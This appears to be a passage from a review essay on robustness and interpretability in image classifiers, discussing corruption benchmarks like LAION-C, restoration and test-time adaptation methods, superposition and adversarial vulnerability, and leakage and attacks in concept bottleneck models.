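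LAION-C uses distortions that should be rare even on the web. It applies six types of distortion, each at five strengths, to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, giving more than 130,000 images. In the laboratory, 19 people looked at distorted images for 2.5 seconds each and chose a class. For each distortion, the table compares the best person, the best of 16 vision models and a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet. Guessing would score about 6%.

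| Distortion | What it does | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | rebuilds the image from small photographs of matching colour | 58.0% | 53.6% | 28.0% |
| Glitched | shifts strips of the image and its colour channels | 78.7% | 78.2% | 20.8% |
| Vertical lines | redraws the image with short, bent lines | 55.3% | 58.2% | 18.8% |
| Geometric shapes | covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 40.4% | 81.0% | 21.2% |
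| Stickers | covers it with patches of other photographs | 35.7% | 53.4% | 7.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | lightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% | 23.4% |

The best single model, a large vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that newer ones have since overtaken, scored 54.1%. Li and colleagues conclude that the best models really have become better at handling unfamiliar images. Their evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar is good, but it shows only that LAION-C is less familiar than ImageNet-C. LAION-C was about 70 from the web images on a standard measure of distance between image collections, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. Images similar to some of LAION-C's, such as photographic mosaics and glitch art, also exist online.

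A high score also doesn't mean that a model recognises the object as people do. Models and people made different mistakes. The models probably relied partly on the background, since some could still pick the right class when stickers at the highest strengths covered about 90% of the object. In real use, such a model may be accurate until an object appears in an unusual place.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of web data either, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training. Pretraining on a huge collection of web images evidently doesn't guarantee robustness. A medium-sized transformer pretrained on LAION scored 36.4%, while another of similar size, trained on the much smaller ImageNet-21K with strong augmentation, scored 47.1%. The second model divides images into smaller patches, which may account for some of its lead.

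### Two recent repairs

Zhang, Wang and Zhao (2025), in *AR2*, try to repair existing networks using class activation maps, which highlight the regions of an image that count towards a given class. Corruption tends to shift or break up these maps. AR2 keeps a frozen copy of the original network and trains a second copy so that its maps for corrupted images match the frozen copy's maps for clean ones. It then trains the second copy on labels to recover accuracy, and alternates between the two stages.

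With a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10-C, AR2 reduced mCE from 94.2% to 30.4%, compared with 42.5% for AugMix. But AR2 trains a separate network on each of the 15 corruptions at medium strength, then tests it on that corruption at all five strengths, whereas AugMix uses one network trained on none of them. AR2's result therefore measures how well a network can learn a known corruption, and using AR2 in practice would require knowing which corruption is present.

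Yang and colleagues looked for features in networks that change little when an image is corrupted. In a ResNet-18, the share of these stable features fell from layer to layer under both noise and fog. Bakiskan had similarly found that the effect of an attack grows as it passes through a normally trained network. Yang and colleagues then switched off half of the first layer's channels and retrained only a final linear classifier on clean images. Corruption reduced accuracy much less when they kept the stable half than when they kept the unstable half.

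Between passes through the training data, Suppress and Diversify keeps the filters with the most stable outputs and replaces the others with flipped or rearranged copies of them. This adds no computation when the network is in use. With a standard ResNet-50, the method reduced mean corruption error (mCE) from 76.7% to 72.4%, but it also reduced accuracy on clean images by 1.2 points.

The new method also helped networks that were already more robust. A modern training recipe with stronger augmentation had reduced ResNet-50's mCE to 66.5%, and adding the method reduced it further to 61.5%. The recipe alone reduced mCE more than the method did on the standard network. The gains did not always carry over to unfamiliar corruptions. With AugMix, the method lowered mCE on ImageNet-C from 72.8% to 68.1% but raised it slightly on ImageNet-C̄, from 74.8% to 75.4%.

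### Training data or end-to-end training?

The clearest evidence on the cause comes from a test Li and colleagues ran to check that LAION-C was solvable. They took a large transformer that averaged 57% accuracy on the six distortions and trained it further on ImageNet photographs with the same distortions. Its average rose to 88%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.2%. The architecture stayed the same, so the failures came largely from what the model had not seen in training, and end-to-end training did not prevent fixing them.

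In *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) found that the frequencies a network is sensitive to depend on its training method and architecture as well as its dataset. When Chang and colleagues smoothed CLIP's activation function, the model's sensitivity to high frequencies fell from 2.06 to 1.36 on their scale, while its sensitivity to low frequencies stayed at about 3.3.

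None of these experiments shortens the gradient's path while holding the data and architecture fixed, so they can't rule out some effect of end-to-end training. But they make it unlikely to be the main cause, because a block trained on its own loss would learn from the same clean photographs, and its training would do no more to prepare it for fog.

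## Do separate correction modules cope better with blur and weather?

A car's camera can face rain, fog and glare at once. ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, so it can't capture how corruptions interact, as *TESTNAV* (2026) points out. A modular design ought to suit combinations. Six corruptions can form 57 combinations of two or more, even ignoring order, and a system with one module per corruption might handle all 57 after training on only the six. Mason, Sasaki and colleagues tested this idea in *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, the most direct comparison so far between a single network and a set of correction modules.

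### One module per corruption

Each training image appeared in seven versions, the clean original and six copies with one corruption each: low contrast, Gaussian blur, impulse noise, inverted colours, a 90° rotation or a swirl. The tests used 160 combinations of these corruptions, with all 30 ordered pairs, 40 sets of three, and 30 sets each of four, five and six. Order matters because blurring a noisy image gives a different result from adding noise to a blurred one. The images came from CIFAR-10, EMNIST (handwritten characters in 47 classes) and FaceScrub (photographs of 388 people).

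The simplest of the three methods trains one network on all seven versions with the cross-entropy loss. The contrastive method also uses one network, but adds a loss that encourages invariance, meaning similar features for the same image whatever the corruption:

$$-\log \frac{\exp\big(\cos(z, z^{+})/\tau\big)}{\sum_{z^{-}} \exp\big(\cos(z, z^{-})/\tau\big)}$$

Here z is the list of features just before the final layer, z⁺ is the same list for the same image under another corruption, and each z⁻ belongs to a different image in the batch. The loss falls as z becomes more similar to z⁺ and less similar to each z⁻. The constant τ, set to 0.15, controls how sharply the loss changes with these similarities.

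The modular method freezes a network trained on clean images. For each corruption, Mason and colleagues insert a module, a few extra layers between two existing ones, and train it to turn the features of a corrupted image into those of the clean original. The training loss combines the contrastive loss at the module's output with cross-entropy at the network's output. The cross-entropy gradient reaches the module through the frozen later layers, so this experiment tests a modular structure but not local training.

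Each module is tried at every position for five passes through the data, then placed where validation accuracy is best on the corruption it is meant to correct. At test time, only the modules for the corruptions in the image are switched on. Modules nearer the input run first.

### Accuracy on combined corruptions

On single corruptions, all three methods came close to the accuracy of a network trained and tested on clean images. Accuracy fell as the number of corruptions increased. With two corruptions, both single-network methods stayed far above chance, but with five or six they rarely beat it. The modular method had the highest average accuracy for every number of corruptions on all three datasets, except for pairs of corruptions on FaceScrub, where the contrastive network was slightly ahead.

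Neither single-network method matched its clean accuracy on any pair of corruptions, even those that should have been easy. Inverting an image's colours and rotating it, for example, destroys no information.

The contrastive loss helped only a little, mostly on CIFAR-10. This surprised Mason and colleagues, since much earlier work assumes that invariance to the training corruptions will carry over to new ones. They measured invariance for each neuron near the output by taking the class it responds to most and scaling its responses to run from 0 to 1. In their example, a neuron's response was 1.000 for clean images, 0.998 under low contrast and 0.955 under blur. Its invariance score is 1 minus the largest gap between these responses, or 0.955. But its response dropped to 0.638 when both corruptions were present, which shows that a neuron can be nearly invariant to each corruption alone and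 still be strongly affected by the two together.

On EMNIST, invariance to single corruptions had no meaningful correlation with accuracy on combinations of them. The same was mostly true on the other datasets, although the plain single network showed a positive correlation on CIFAR-10.

### How much does the extra information explain?

Only the modular method gets a list of the corruptions in each test image. Mason and colleagues could have made the test fairer by giving the single network the same list as an extra input, or by making the modular system identify the corruptions itself, but they did neither.

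Another modular system also receives the list of corruptions in each image. It has a separate autoencoder for each corruption, a network trained to turn a corrupted image into a clean one. The system runs the relevant autoencoders in sequence and then classifies the result. It did relatively poorly on images with two or three corruptions, so the list is not enough by itself, and correcting features inside the network seems to help. With more corruptions, the autoencoders often beat every other method. Because two quite different systems with the list did well on these heavily corrupted images, the list is a more likely explanation for the advantage.

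Mistakes in identifying the corruptions would also add up. Suppose a detector judges the presence of each of the six corruptions correctly 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would judge all six correctly for only about 74% of images.

The results depend heavily on the random seed too, mainly because different runs put the modules in different positions. Positions that work equally well for single corruptions can perform very differently on combinations. With another seed, the modular method did better on sets of five corruptions on CIFAR-10 but substantially worse on FaceScrub. Mason and colleagues ran three seeds and featured the one they found most instructive, so the main result is less secure than it looks. The order the modules run in also affects accuracy, and the best order isn't always obvious.

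Training needs a clean copy of every corrupted image, which is easy to get with artificial corruptions but very hard with real fog. The contrastive network uses the same pairs, so this requirement can't explain why it did worse. The experiment is good evidence that modules can use knowledge of the corruptions, but weak evidence that they would beat a single network without that knowledge.

### Cleaning the image before recognition

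A more common modular design puts a restorer in front of the recogniser to remove fog, rain or blur. It resembles purification against attacks, except that no attacker is trying to manipulate the restorer. To find out whether it helps, researchers need to compare it with training the recogniser on degraded images.

Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, made this comparison for small drones in the sky. They estimated the distance d to each point in a photograph and added fog with the standard formula

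$$I = J\,t + A\,(1-t), \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

where J is the clear image, A the colour of the fog, and t the share of light that gets through. Distances run from 0 to 1. For the farthest points, t is 20% in medium fog (β = 1.6) and under 3% in heavy fog (β = 3.6).

They trained detectors with different shares of foggy images, then tested each one on foggy images and on the same images after a separate network had removed the fog. The table gives tracking scores for one of their videos. The score is 1 minus the ratio of errors (missed drones, false alarms and confused identities) to true drone positions, so 1 is perfect.

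| Detector | Foggy share of training images | Medium fog | Medium fog, dehazed | Heavy fog | Heavy fog, dehazed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | none | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| Small | half | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Small | all | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Larger | none | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Larger | half | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| Larger | all | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.76 |

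Dehazing substantially improved the performance of detectors that had never trained on fog. For detectors that had, it made little difference in medium fog and was as likely to hurt as to help in heavy fog. Results from a single video are erratic, but detection results on a separate set of photographs followed the same pattern for all three sizes of detector. The test also favored the dehazing model, which had trained on fog generated with the same formula as the test fog.

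Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Restore What Matters*, found something similar for faces filmed through turbulent air, which blurs and warps the image. A recogniser trained without low-quality footage ranked the right person among its top 20 candidates 65.1% of the time, and restoring the test videos raised this to 67.2%. Adding low-quality footage to the training set instead raised it to 73.9%, and restoration then added only 0.6 points. In both studies, better training data for the recogniser helped more than a separate correction module. *Salient Object Detection in Complex Weather Conditions via Noise Indicators* (2025) draws the same conclusion from earlier work on object detection.

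Restoration still helps when the recogniser can't be retrained. In *Continual All-in-One Adverse Weather Removal with Knowledge Replay* (2024), restoration raised a fixed detector's average precision on foggy street scenes by 2.94 points. *StomaD2* (2026) reports markedly better detection of the pores on plant leaves after restoration, even with motion blur.

But a poor restorer can make results worse than using no restorer. According to *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026), two weak dehazers lowered the precision of a detector trained on clear images by 3 to 8 points. Guo and colleagues explain that a face restorer fills in missing detail from what it has learned about typical faces, which can make one person look like another.

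Some corruptions also matter less to a classifier than to a person. In *Computational imaging through turbid, bubbly and flowing water near the telescope* (2026), a classifier identified 96.8% of objects in single raw frames taken through water and 97.2% after restoration, a difference well within the margin of error. Restoration clearly helped in only one condition, clear water churned by a motor and full of bubbles, where accuracy rose from 80.7% to 91.3%.

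### Training the restorer and the recogniser together

A restorer usually learns to make images look right, which is a different goal from making them recognisable. In *TaskIR*, Tu, Yan and colleagues (2026) compared 11 restorers on ImageNet photographs with eight kinds of damage. One restorer scored 28.23 decibels on PSNR, a standard measure of closeness to the clean image, and classification accuracy on its output was 72.1%. Another had a lower PSNR, 27.75 decibels, but accuracy on its output was 72.6%.

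The natural remedy is to let the recogniser's error train the restorer. Guo and colleagues pass the gradient of the recognition loss back through the recogniser, and through the step that straightens the face, into the restorer. They add a second loss that penalises the restorer for drifting from a frozen copy of itself:

$$L_{\text{recognition}} + \lambda\,\big\| R_{\text{frozen}}(y) - R(y) \big\|_1$$

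where y is the degraded video and R the restorer. They also use a gate, a small classifier that sends videos straight to the recogniser if they are already clean enough. In the table, "matches accepted" is the share of true matches the system accepts when it lets through 0.1% of false ones. "Searches missed" is the share of searches that fail to identify a person in the database, at a threshold that gives false matches for 1% of people outside it.

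| System | Matches accepted | Right person in top 20 | Searches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restoration | 62.6% | 87.2% | 51.2% |
| Restorer trained separately | 63.5% | 86.5% | 51.6% |
| The same, with the gate | 63.3% | 86.9% | 49.9% |
| Gate and joint training | 64.1% | 87.4% | 49.9% |

The separately trained restorer improved one measure and worsened the other two. Joint training gave the best results, but its gains over the third row are under a point. The gate, which leaves some images unchanged, produced the whole reduction in missed searches and helped about as much as joint training.

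When Guo and colleagues dropped the second loss and trained the restorer on the recognition loss alone, it stopped restoring images. Its PSNR fell from 31.9 to 15.7 decibels, a squared error about 42 times as large. Recognition barely changed on two measures, but the share of missed searches rose to 52.5%. Glasmachers had described this problem, in which training on a final loss alone does not make a part keep its intended role. Guo and colleagues suspect that the restorer overfitted to a small training set. A loss tied to the restorer's own job fixed the problem without cutting off the end-to-end gradient.

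Other evidence for joint training is positive but modest. *MWFormer* (2024) reports that adding a recognition loss when training a restorer for several kinds of weather improved object detection. TaskIR keeps the recogniser frozen and uses its features to refine the restored image. Its accuracy on the damaged ImageNet photographs was 73.00%, against 72.95% for the best of the other restorers, which Tu and colleagues had also trained with feedback from recognition.

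### Identifying the corruption automatically

A system could also try to identify the corruptions itself, which can be easy when there are few options. In *ADAM-Dehaze* (2025), a classifier judged the density of haze correctly in 99.8% of 5,000 test images. Real weather is harder to sort into categories, and mistakes can make results worse. *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) analyses a simplified model in which a router sends each input to a specialised expert. The experts can handle noise better than one general model when inputs go to the right expert, but they can do worse when inputs go to the wrong one.

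Another approach avoids naming the corruption and adjusts the network to whatever images arrive. Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale each feature x to

$$a\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma} + b$$

where μ and σ are the feature's average and standard deviation in the training data, and a and b are learned. Corruption changes the true average and spread, so the stored values no longer fit. Test-time adaptation can replace them with values computed from the current batch of test images, without labels or gradients.

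For example, suppose a feature has an average of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 in clear weather, and fog changes these to 3 and 0.5. Two foggy images with values of 3.5 and 2.5 lie one standard deviation above and below the new average. With a = 1 and b = 0, normalizing with the stored statistics gives 1.5 and 0.5, so both appear above average. Normalizing with the new statistics gives 1 and −1, as in clear weather.

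Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, tested this on CIFAR-10-C with an ordinary WideResNet trained on clean images. Average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 85.6%. They also tested Tent, which goes a step further and adjusts a and b by gradient descent to make the network's predictions more confident. It reached 86.8%. The gains, in percentage points, varied greatly by type of corruption:

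| Corruption | New statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 25.94 | 27.95 |
| Blur | 14.40 | 15.42 |
| Digital | 7.26 | 8.37 |
| Weather | 4.55 | 5.10 |

Accuracy improved least on weather corruptions, partly because the network already handled them fairly well. The new statistics lowered accuracy in 7 of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, all of them mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus. The losses were small, such as 0.8 points for the mildest change in brightness. Augmentation does at least as well without changing the network at test time, since AugMix raised a WideResNet's accuracy to 88.8% on the same benchmark.

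Every batch in these tests also had 200 images with the same corruption at the same severity, so the batch statistics described exactly the damage that needed correcting. Batches of 32 still worked well on six of the corruptions, with 82.3% accuracy, compared with 83.6% for batches of 512 and 68.5% without adaptation. But a system may have to classify camera images one at a time, and the survey *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026) calls reliance on batch size unrealistic. It describes a method that estimates the statistics for each image and refines them with a running average of earlier ones.

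### Routing when corruptions are mixed

In *MoETTA*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) removed the hint by mixing all 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, in the same batches. They cite a strong adaptation method whose accuracy falls from 71.3% to 65.9% when corruptions are mixed. To see why, they used Tent to adapt a network to each corruption separately and compared the weight changes. The average cosine similarity was 0.69, and close to zero for some pairs. A single set of adjustments therefore has to compromise between corruptions that need different ones.

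MoETTA gives each normalisation layer several experts, each with its own small corrections to a and b. At every layer, a router uses the image's average features to pick one expert, without a label for the type of corruption. The router and the experts learn during testing from one combined loss, which rewards confident predictions and spreads images across the experts.

A vision transformer's accuracy on the mixture was 55.5% without adaptation, 63.2% with Tent and 67.2% with MoETTA. The best earlier method reached 66.2% but needed training on extra images beforehand. MoETTA takes about two and a half times as long as the unadapted network, and only slightly longer than Tent.

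Fan and colleagues credit the routing, but the large accuracy drops in some of their ablations probably come from settings that suit only the full method. Forcing every image in a batch to use the same expert cut accuracy to 28.7%, far below the unadapted network. Removing the experts altogether cut it to 22.4%, although Tent has no experts either and reaches 63.2%. In a milder and more informative ablation, the router was trained only to spread images evenly, not to reduce the confidence loss, and accuracy was still 65.2%. This gain over Tent is about half of MoETTA's, so having several sets of corrections seems to matter about as much as learning which images should share them.

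## Does end-to-end training make networks harder to interpret?

Critics of end-to-end training say it makes networks opaque as well as fragile. They hope that readable parts would make a network's faults easier to find, and some also expect such a network to fail less often. The first could be true without the second. For example, a bird classifier might label a straight beak as hooked and then name the wrong species, even though anyone who compared the label with the beak could find the fault.

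*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms people can understand. Understanding is hard to measure, so most experiments measure something simpler. For example, researchers can switch off a group of neurons and see which classes the network stops recognising, or remove connections until only the few that a class depends on remain.

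They can also measure how selective a neuron is. Take the neuron's average response to each class, scale the responses to add up to 1, and compute their entropy H, which is highest when all the responses are equal. The selectivity score is

$$\frac{H_{\max} - H}{H_{\max}}$$

With 100 classes, a neuron scores 0 if it responds equally to all of them, 0.5 if it responds equally to ten, and 1 if it responds to only one. A neuron with a high score is easier to label, but a high score doesn't guarantee that people will understand the network better.

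### Five features in two neurons

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers superposition as an explanation. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has neurons by representing each feature as a direction, meaning a pattern of activity across the neurons, and letting the directions overlap.

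In their smallest example, a network has to compress five numbers, each the strength of one feature, into two neurons and then reconstruct them. When the features are usually present, the network stores the two most important at right angles and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon.

Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart and have a cosine of 0.31. The others are 144° apart, with a cosine of −0.81. The network's reading of feature 1 is therefore

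$$x_1 + 0.31\,(x_2 + x_5) - 0.81\,(x_3 + x_4)$$

If only feature 2 is present, with strength 1, feature 1 gets a false reading of 0.31. The network can subtract about that much and let a ReLU set the remainder to zero. This works well as long as the features rarely occur together.

An attacker can change all five numbers at once. Without overlap, a perturbation of length 0.1 moves the reading of feature 1 by at most 0.1. In the pentagon, the attacker can change each number in proportion to its coefficient above. The coefficients have a combined length of √2.5, so a perturbation of the same length moves the reading by 0.158. With n features spread evenly over m neurons, overlap multiplies the reading's sensitivity by √(n/m). This factor grows slowly, and even 100 features per neuron would make the reading only ten times as sensitive.

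### Does superposition make real networks fragile?

Elhage and colleagues tested whether superposition makes networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, using toy networks and perturbations a tenth as long as the average input. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per neuron. They were reluctant to say how much superposition matters in practice, because other good theories explain adversarial examples without it.

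In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 toy networks to store 100 features in 20 neurons, varying how often the features were present. Rarer features led to more superposition and more vulnerability to attack, apart from a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Changing how often features appear also changes the inputs, so this experiment did not isolate the effect of superposition. When they trained the toy networks adversarially on the same kinds of data, the networks stored fewer features per neuron.

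Nobody can set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a layer's activity from a few active units chosen from a much larger set. It rebuilt activity more accurately for adversarially trained ImageNet networks, and its errors shrank as the networks became more robust. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they can think of no other explanation. But if a robust network's activity varies along fewer directions, almost any compression method would rebuild it more accurately. The paper also calls the networks ResNet18s but gives layer widths that belong to ResNet-50, which leaves some doubt about what they tested.

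Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, ran a cleaner toy experiment by varying the width of a network's hidden layer. The network had to pick the class with the most evidence. When the hidden layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, the feature directions had to overlap, attacks worked, and the perturbations PGD found almost exactly matched those predicted from the overlap. The arrangement of the features also affected whether attacks transferred between networks. When inputs were strongly correlated, separately trained networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98% of attacks transferred, compared with 5% when inputs were uncorrelated.

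The link was weaker in vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the last layer before the output had only two dimensions for ten classes, the overlap between classes predicted how an attack would shift the scores of the classes it wasn't aimed at, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Undefended CIFAR-10 classifiers usually have hundreds of dimensions in that layer, and attacks still fool them on essentially every image, so overlap between classes probably isn't the main cause of their fragility. It could matter more in networks with very strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which confined the transformers' activity to fewer dimensions and raised the correlation again. Overlap between features in earlier layers could matter too. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but not necessary.

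None of these experiments gives a reason to think that the distance the gradient travels makes networks harder to interpret. The toy networks have only two layers, and training a block on its own loss would equally favor packing many features into a few neurons.

### Training networks to split into clusters

Another approach is to make a network divide itself into parts. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, assigned a layer's neurons to clusters and added a reward for keeping the clusters separate. In simplified form, training minimises

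$$L_{\text{cross-entropy}} - \lambda\, C, \qquad C = \frac{\sum_{\text{same cluster}} w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{\text{all}} w_{ij}^2}$$

where w<sub>ij</sub> is the weight between neurons i and j, and λ sets the strength of the reward. With four equal clusters, random weights give a C of about 0.25, and completely separate clusters give 1. In Pythia-70m, a small language model, two passes of further training raised C from 0.24 to 0.97. The reward needs no extra labels, and the gradient of the cross-entropy still passes through every layer, so this is end-to-end training with a modular result.

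Golechha and colleagues then pruned a small CIFAR-10 network to find the circuit, or set of connections, that each class needed. Without the reward, the circuits had 61% more parameters on average. Some clusters also specialised. One cluster could recognise trucks with the others switched off, and the network stopped recognising trucks without it.

The evidence from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, is harder to interpret. For about 30% of the text samples, no single cluster was enough in the ordinary version, compared with about 1% in the clustered version. But for many samples in the clustered version, any one of three clusters was enough on its own. This suggests interchangeable clusters, or a layer that hardly mattered, more than a division of labour.

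Golechha and colleagues report no loss of overall performance but give no table comparing the accuracy of the two versions. They describe the clustered CIFAR-10 network as more than 95% accurate on every class. A network with a single small convolutional layer normally scores far lower than that on new photographs, so the figure may come from the training images.

They did not test robustness, and dividing a layer into clusters could raise or lower it. According to their analysis, clustering greatly reduces the number of nearly perpendicular directions a layer can hold. A network that still needed as many features would have to overlap them more, which could make it easier to attack.

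Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, do report accuracy. They arranged the neurons of a vision transformer on a grid and penalised differences between the weights of neighbours. To test the trained network, they took the 16 neurons most active for a class and copied their activity on an image of that class into the network's processing of an image from another class. The "effect" column compares the resulting change in the network's scores with the change from copying 16 random neurons.

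| Strength of penalty | Accuracy on 100 classes | Effect of the 16 neurons | Neuron selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.2% | 1.68 times random | 0.234 |
| 0.1 | 61.4% | 2.27 times random | 0.235 |
| 1.0 | 59.6% | 2.79 times random | 0.236 |

The penalty concentrated each class's influence in fewer neurons but left individual neurons as hard to label as before. Even at its highest strength, the 16 neurons were only 6% closer together on the grid than without a penalty. The statistics are also weaker than they look, because Ranka and colleagues treat 20 classes in three training runs as 60 separate results. Comparing the runs themselves gives no significant difference.

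*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) tests robustness to random noise. It used a penalty that made small networks modular, then added noise to their neurons. With enough training data for the modular structure to form, these networks made smaller errors than networks trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights. The proposed explanation is that each output in a modular network depends only on the inputs it needs, while a non-modular network can also respond to irrelevant inputs in ways that cancel out on the training data but not under noise. An attacker could exploit these responses too, but withstanding random noise is much easier than withstanding an attack.

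### Concepts that carry hidden information

Clusters form without labels, so someone still has to work out what each one does. Concept bottleneck models are instead trained to predict concepts that people have already named. With Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, a person can read the predicted attributes, correct a wrong one and get a new species prediction.

This works as intended only if each concept means what its label says. Suppose ravens and crows both count as "black wings: yes". The first part of the model, g, might learn to output 0.97 for ravens and 0.90 for crows. Both round to "yes", but the second part, f, can use the difference to tell the species apart. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures this leakage as

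$$I(y;\, \hat{c} \mid c)$$

which is the information that the exact scores ĉ give about the label y beyond what the yes-or-no concepts c already give. In the example, with equal numbers of ravens and crows, the yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish the species at all and the exact score does so perfectly, so the leakage is one bit.

Joint training encourages leakage, because the gradient of the species loss can adjust the scores to carry any information that helps f predict the species. In independent training, f is trained on the true yes-or-no attributes instead of g's scores, so it can't learn to use extra information in those scores. Concept accuracy barely reflects this difference. In Koh and colleagues' x-ray task, the average concept error was 0.543 with joint training and 0.529 with independent training, a gap no larger than the variation between runs.

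However, cutting the gradient is not enough to stop leakage. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found it even in sequential training, where g learns the concepts before f is trained. Even randomly chosen concepts unrelated to the task leaked, and adding more of them made the leakage worse. The concept scores still varied with the image, and together they contained enough information for f to predict the label.

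The reliable way to prevent leakage is to train the parts independently and pass only yes-or-no answers between them. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers performance, because the two parts can't adapt to each other. In the bird results, the independently trained model was about four points less accurate than the jointly trained one, but this is only a rough guide to the loss, because the independent model still passed exact scores to f when in use.

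*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) introduces a test for leakage that shuffles the concept labels among the training images, so that they carry no information about the image or its class, and then retrains the model. If the model can still classify images well, it must be getting information about the class some other way. The paper's own design, LC-CBM, showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. An earlier design, LF-CBM, leaked strongly because its final classifier takes continuous concept scores as input.

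### Attacks on the explanation

An attacker may want to change a model's explanation without changing its answer. Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, built three such attacks on concept bottleneck models. One erases a concept the model had detected, another introduces one it had not, and the third does both. In each case, the attacker looks for a perturbation within an ℓ∞ limit that moves the chosen concepts across the detection threshold while keeping the predicted label the same.

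In one example, an attack on a knee x-ray makes the model report severe bone spurs without changing its overall grade for the disease. A doctor who trusted the concepts might treat a problem the patient does not have, and could not detect the error from the grade, which would still be correct.

Sinha and colleagues found that concepts were easier to attack after joint training than after sequential training. The structure and labels were the same in both cases, and the main difference was whether the label's gradient reached g. This gives some support to the strong claim about end-to-end training, but only for the concepts. A simpler explanation may be that f relies on leaked details more than on whether a concept crosses the threshold, so an attacker can push the concept across without changing the label. In that case, joint training would have weakened the link between the concepts and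 the label without making g itself more fragile.

Their defence also keeps the end-to-end gradient. They train g on the concepts alone for the first half of training, then train both parts together, and they add adversarial training against attacks on the concepts.

*Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack that changes the predicted label but not the predicted concepts. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD) to change the label, and whenever a concept is close to changing, it cancels or reverses the pixel changes responsible. The attack works only if the classifier receives exact concept scores or information that bypasses the concepts. If the classifier receives only yes-or-no concepts, the same concepts always give the same label. Such a strict bottleneck therefore guarantees that the label follows from the stated concepts,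 but an attacker can still change both.

### Adversarial training makes gradients easier to read

Adversarial training can also make an end-to-end network easier to interpret, without dividing it into named parts. An input gradient measures how much each pixel affects a network's output. When displayed as a picture, the gradient of a network trained without it usually looks like noise. In 2019 Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the gradients of adversarially trained networks line up with features that people recognise, such as the edges of objects.

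This makes sense because the attack in adversarial training finds faint, meaningless patterns that change the output, and training then reduces the network's sensitivity to them. The changes that still have a large effect tend to alter the visible object.

In *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025) compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks as models of the brain. They used scans of four people who had each looked at the same 1,000 photographs, and focused on brain areas that respond to faces, bodies and places. For each network, they fitted a linear formula to predict the scans from its features. The two kinds of network predicted the scans about equally well.

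They then perturbed the photographs too slightly for people to notice. This drastically changed the predictions of the ordinary networks but had much less effect on the adversarially trained ones. Next, they let each perturbation grow until it changed the prediction by a set amount. With an adversarially trained network, raising the predicted response of the face area made the image look more like a face, and lowering it made facial features fade. With ordinary networks, the image did not visibly change.

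The robust networks needed much larger perturbations, which are easier to see, so the images alone are not a fair comparison of legibility. Better evidence is that the robust networks' perturbations also changed the predictions of other networks, far more than random noise of the same size did. McNeal and Ratan Murty argue that robust networks are closer to how the brain represents images. They haven't yet shown the altered images to people in a scanner, so this remains a prediction.

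End-to-end training can produce readable gradients. Adversarial training can do this even though the gradient of one final loss still reaches every layer and the network has no named concepts or separate parts. However, a readable gradient explains much less than a list of concepts would.

### Do readable parts help people find faults?

Adversarially trained networks are often both robust and legible, but the training produces both properties, so finding them together doesn't show that legibility prevents errors. The part-based classifiers of Sitawarin and colleagues are a better test. They produced a readable map of an animal's head, body and feet, but without adversarial training they classified no images correctly under AutoAttack.

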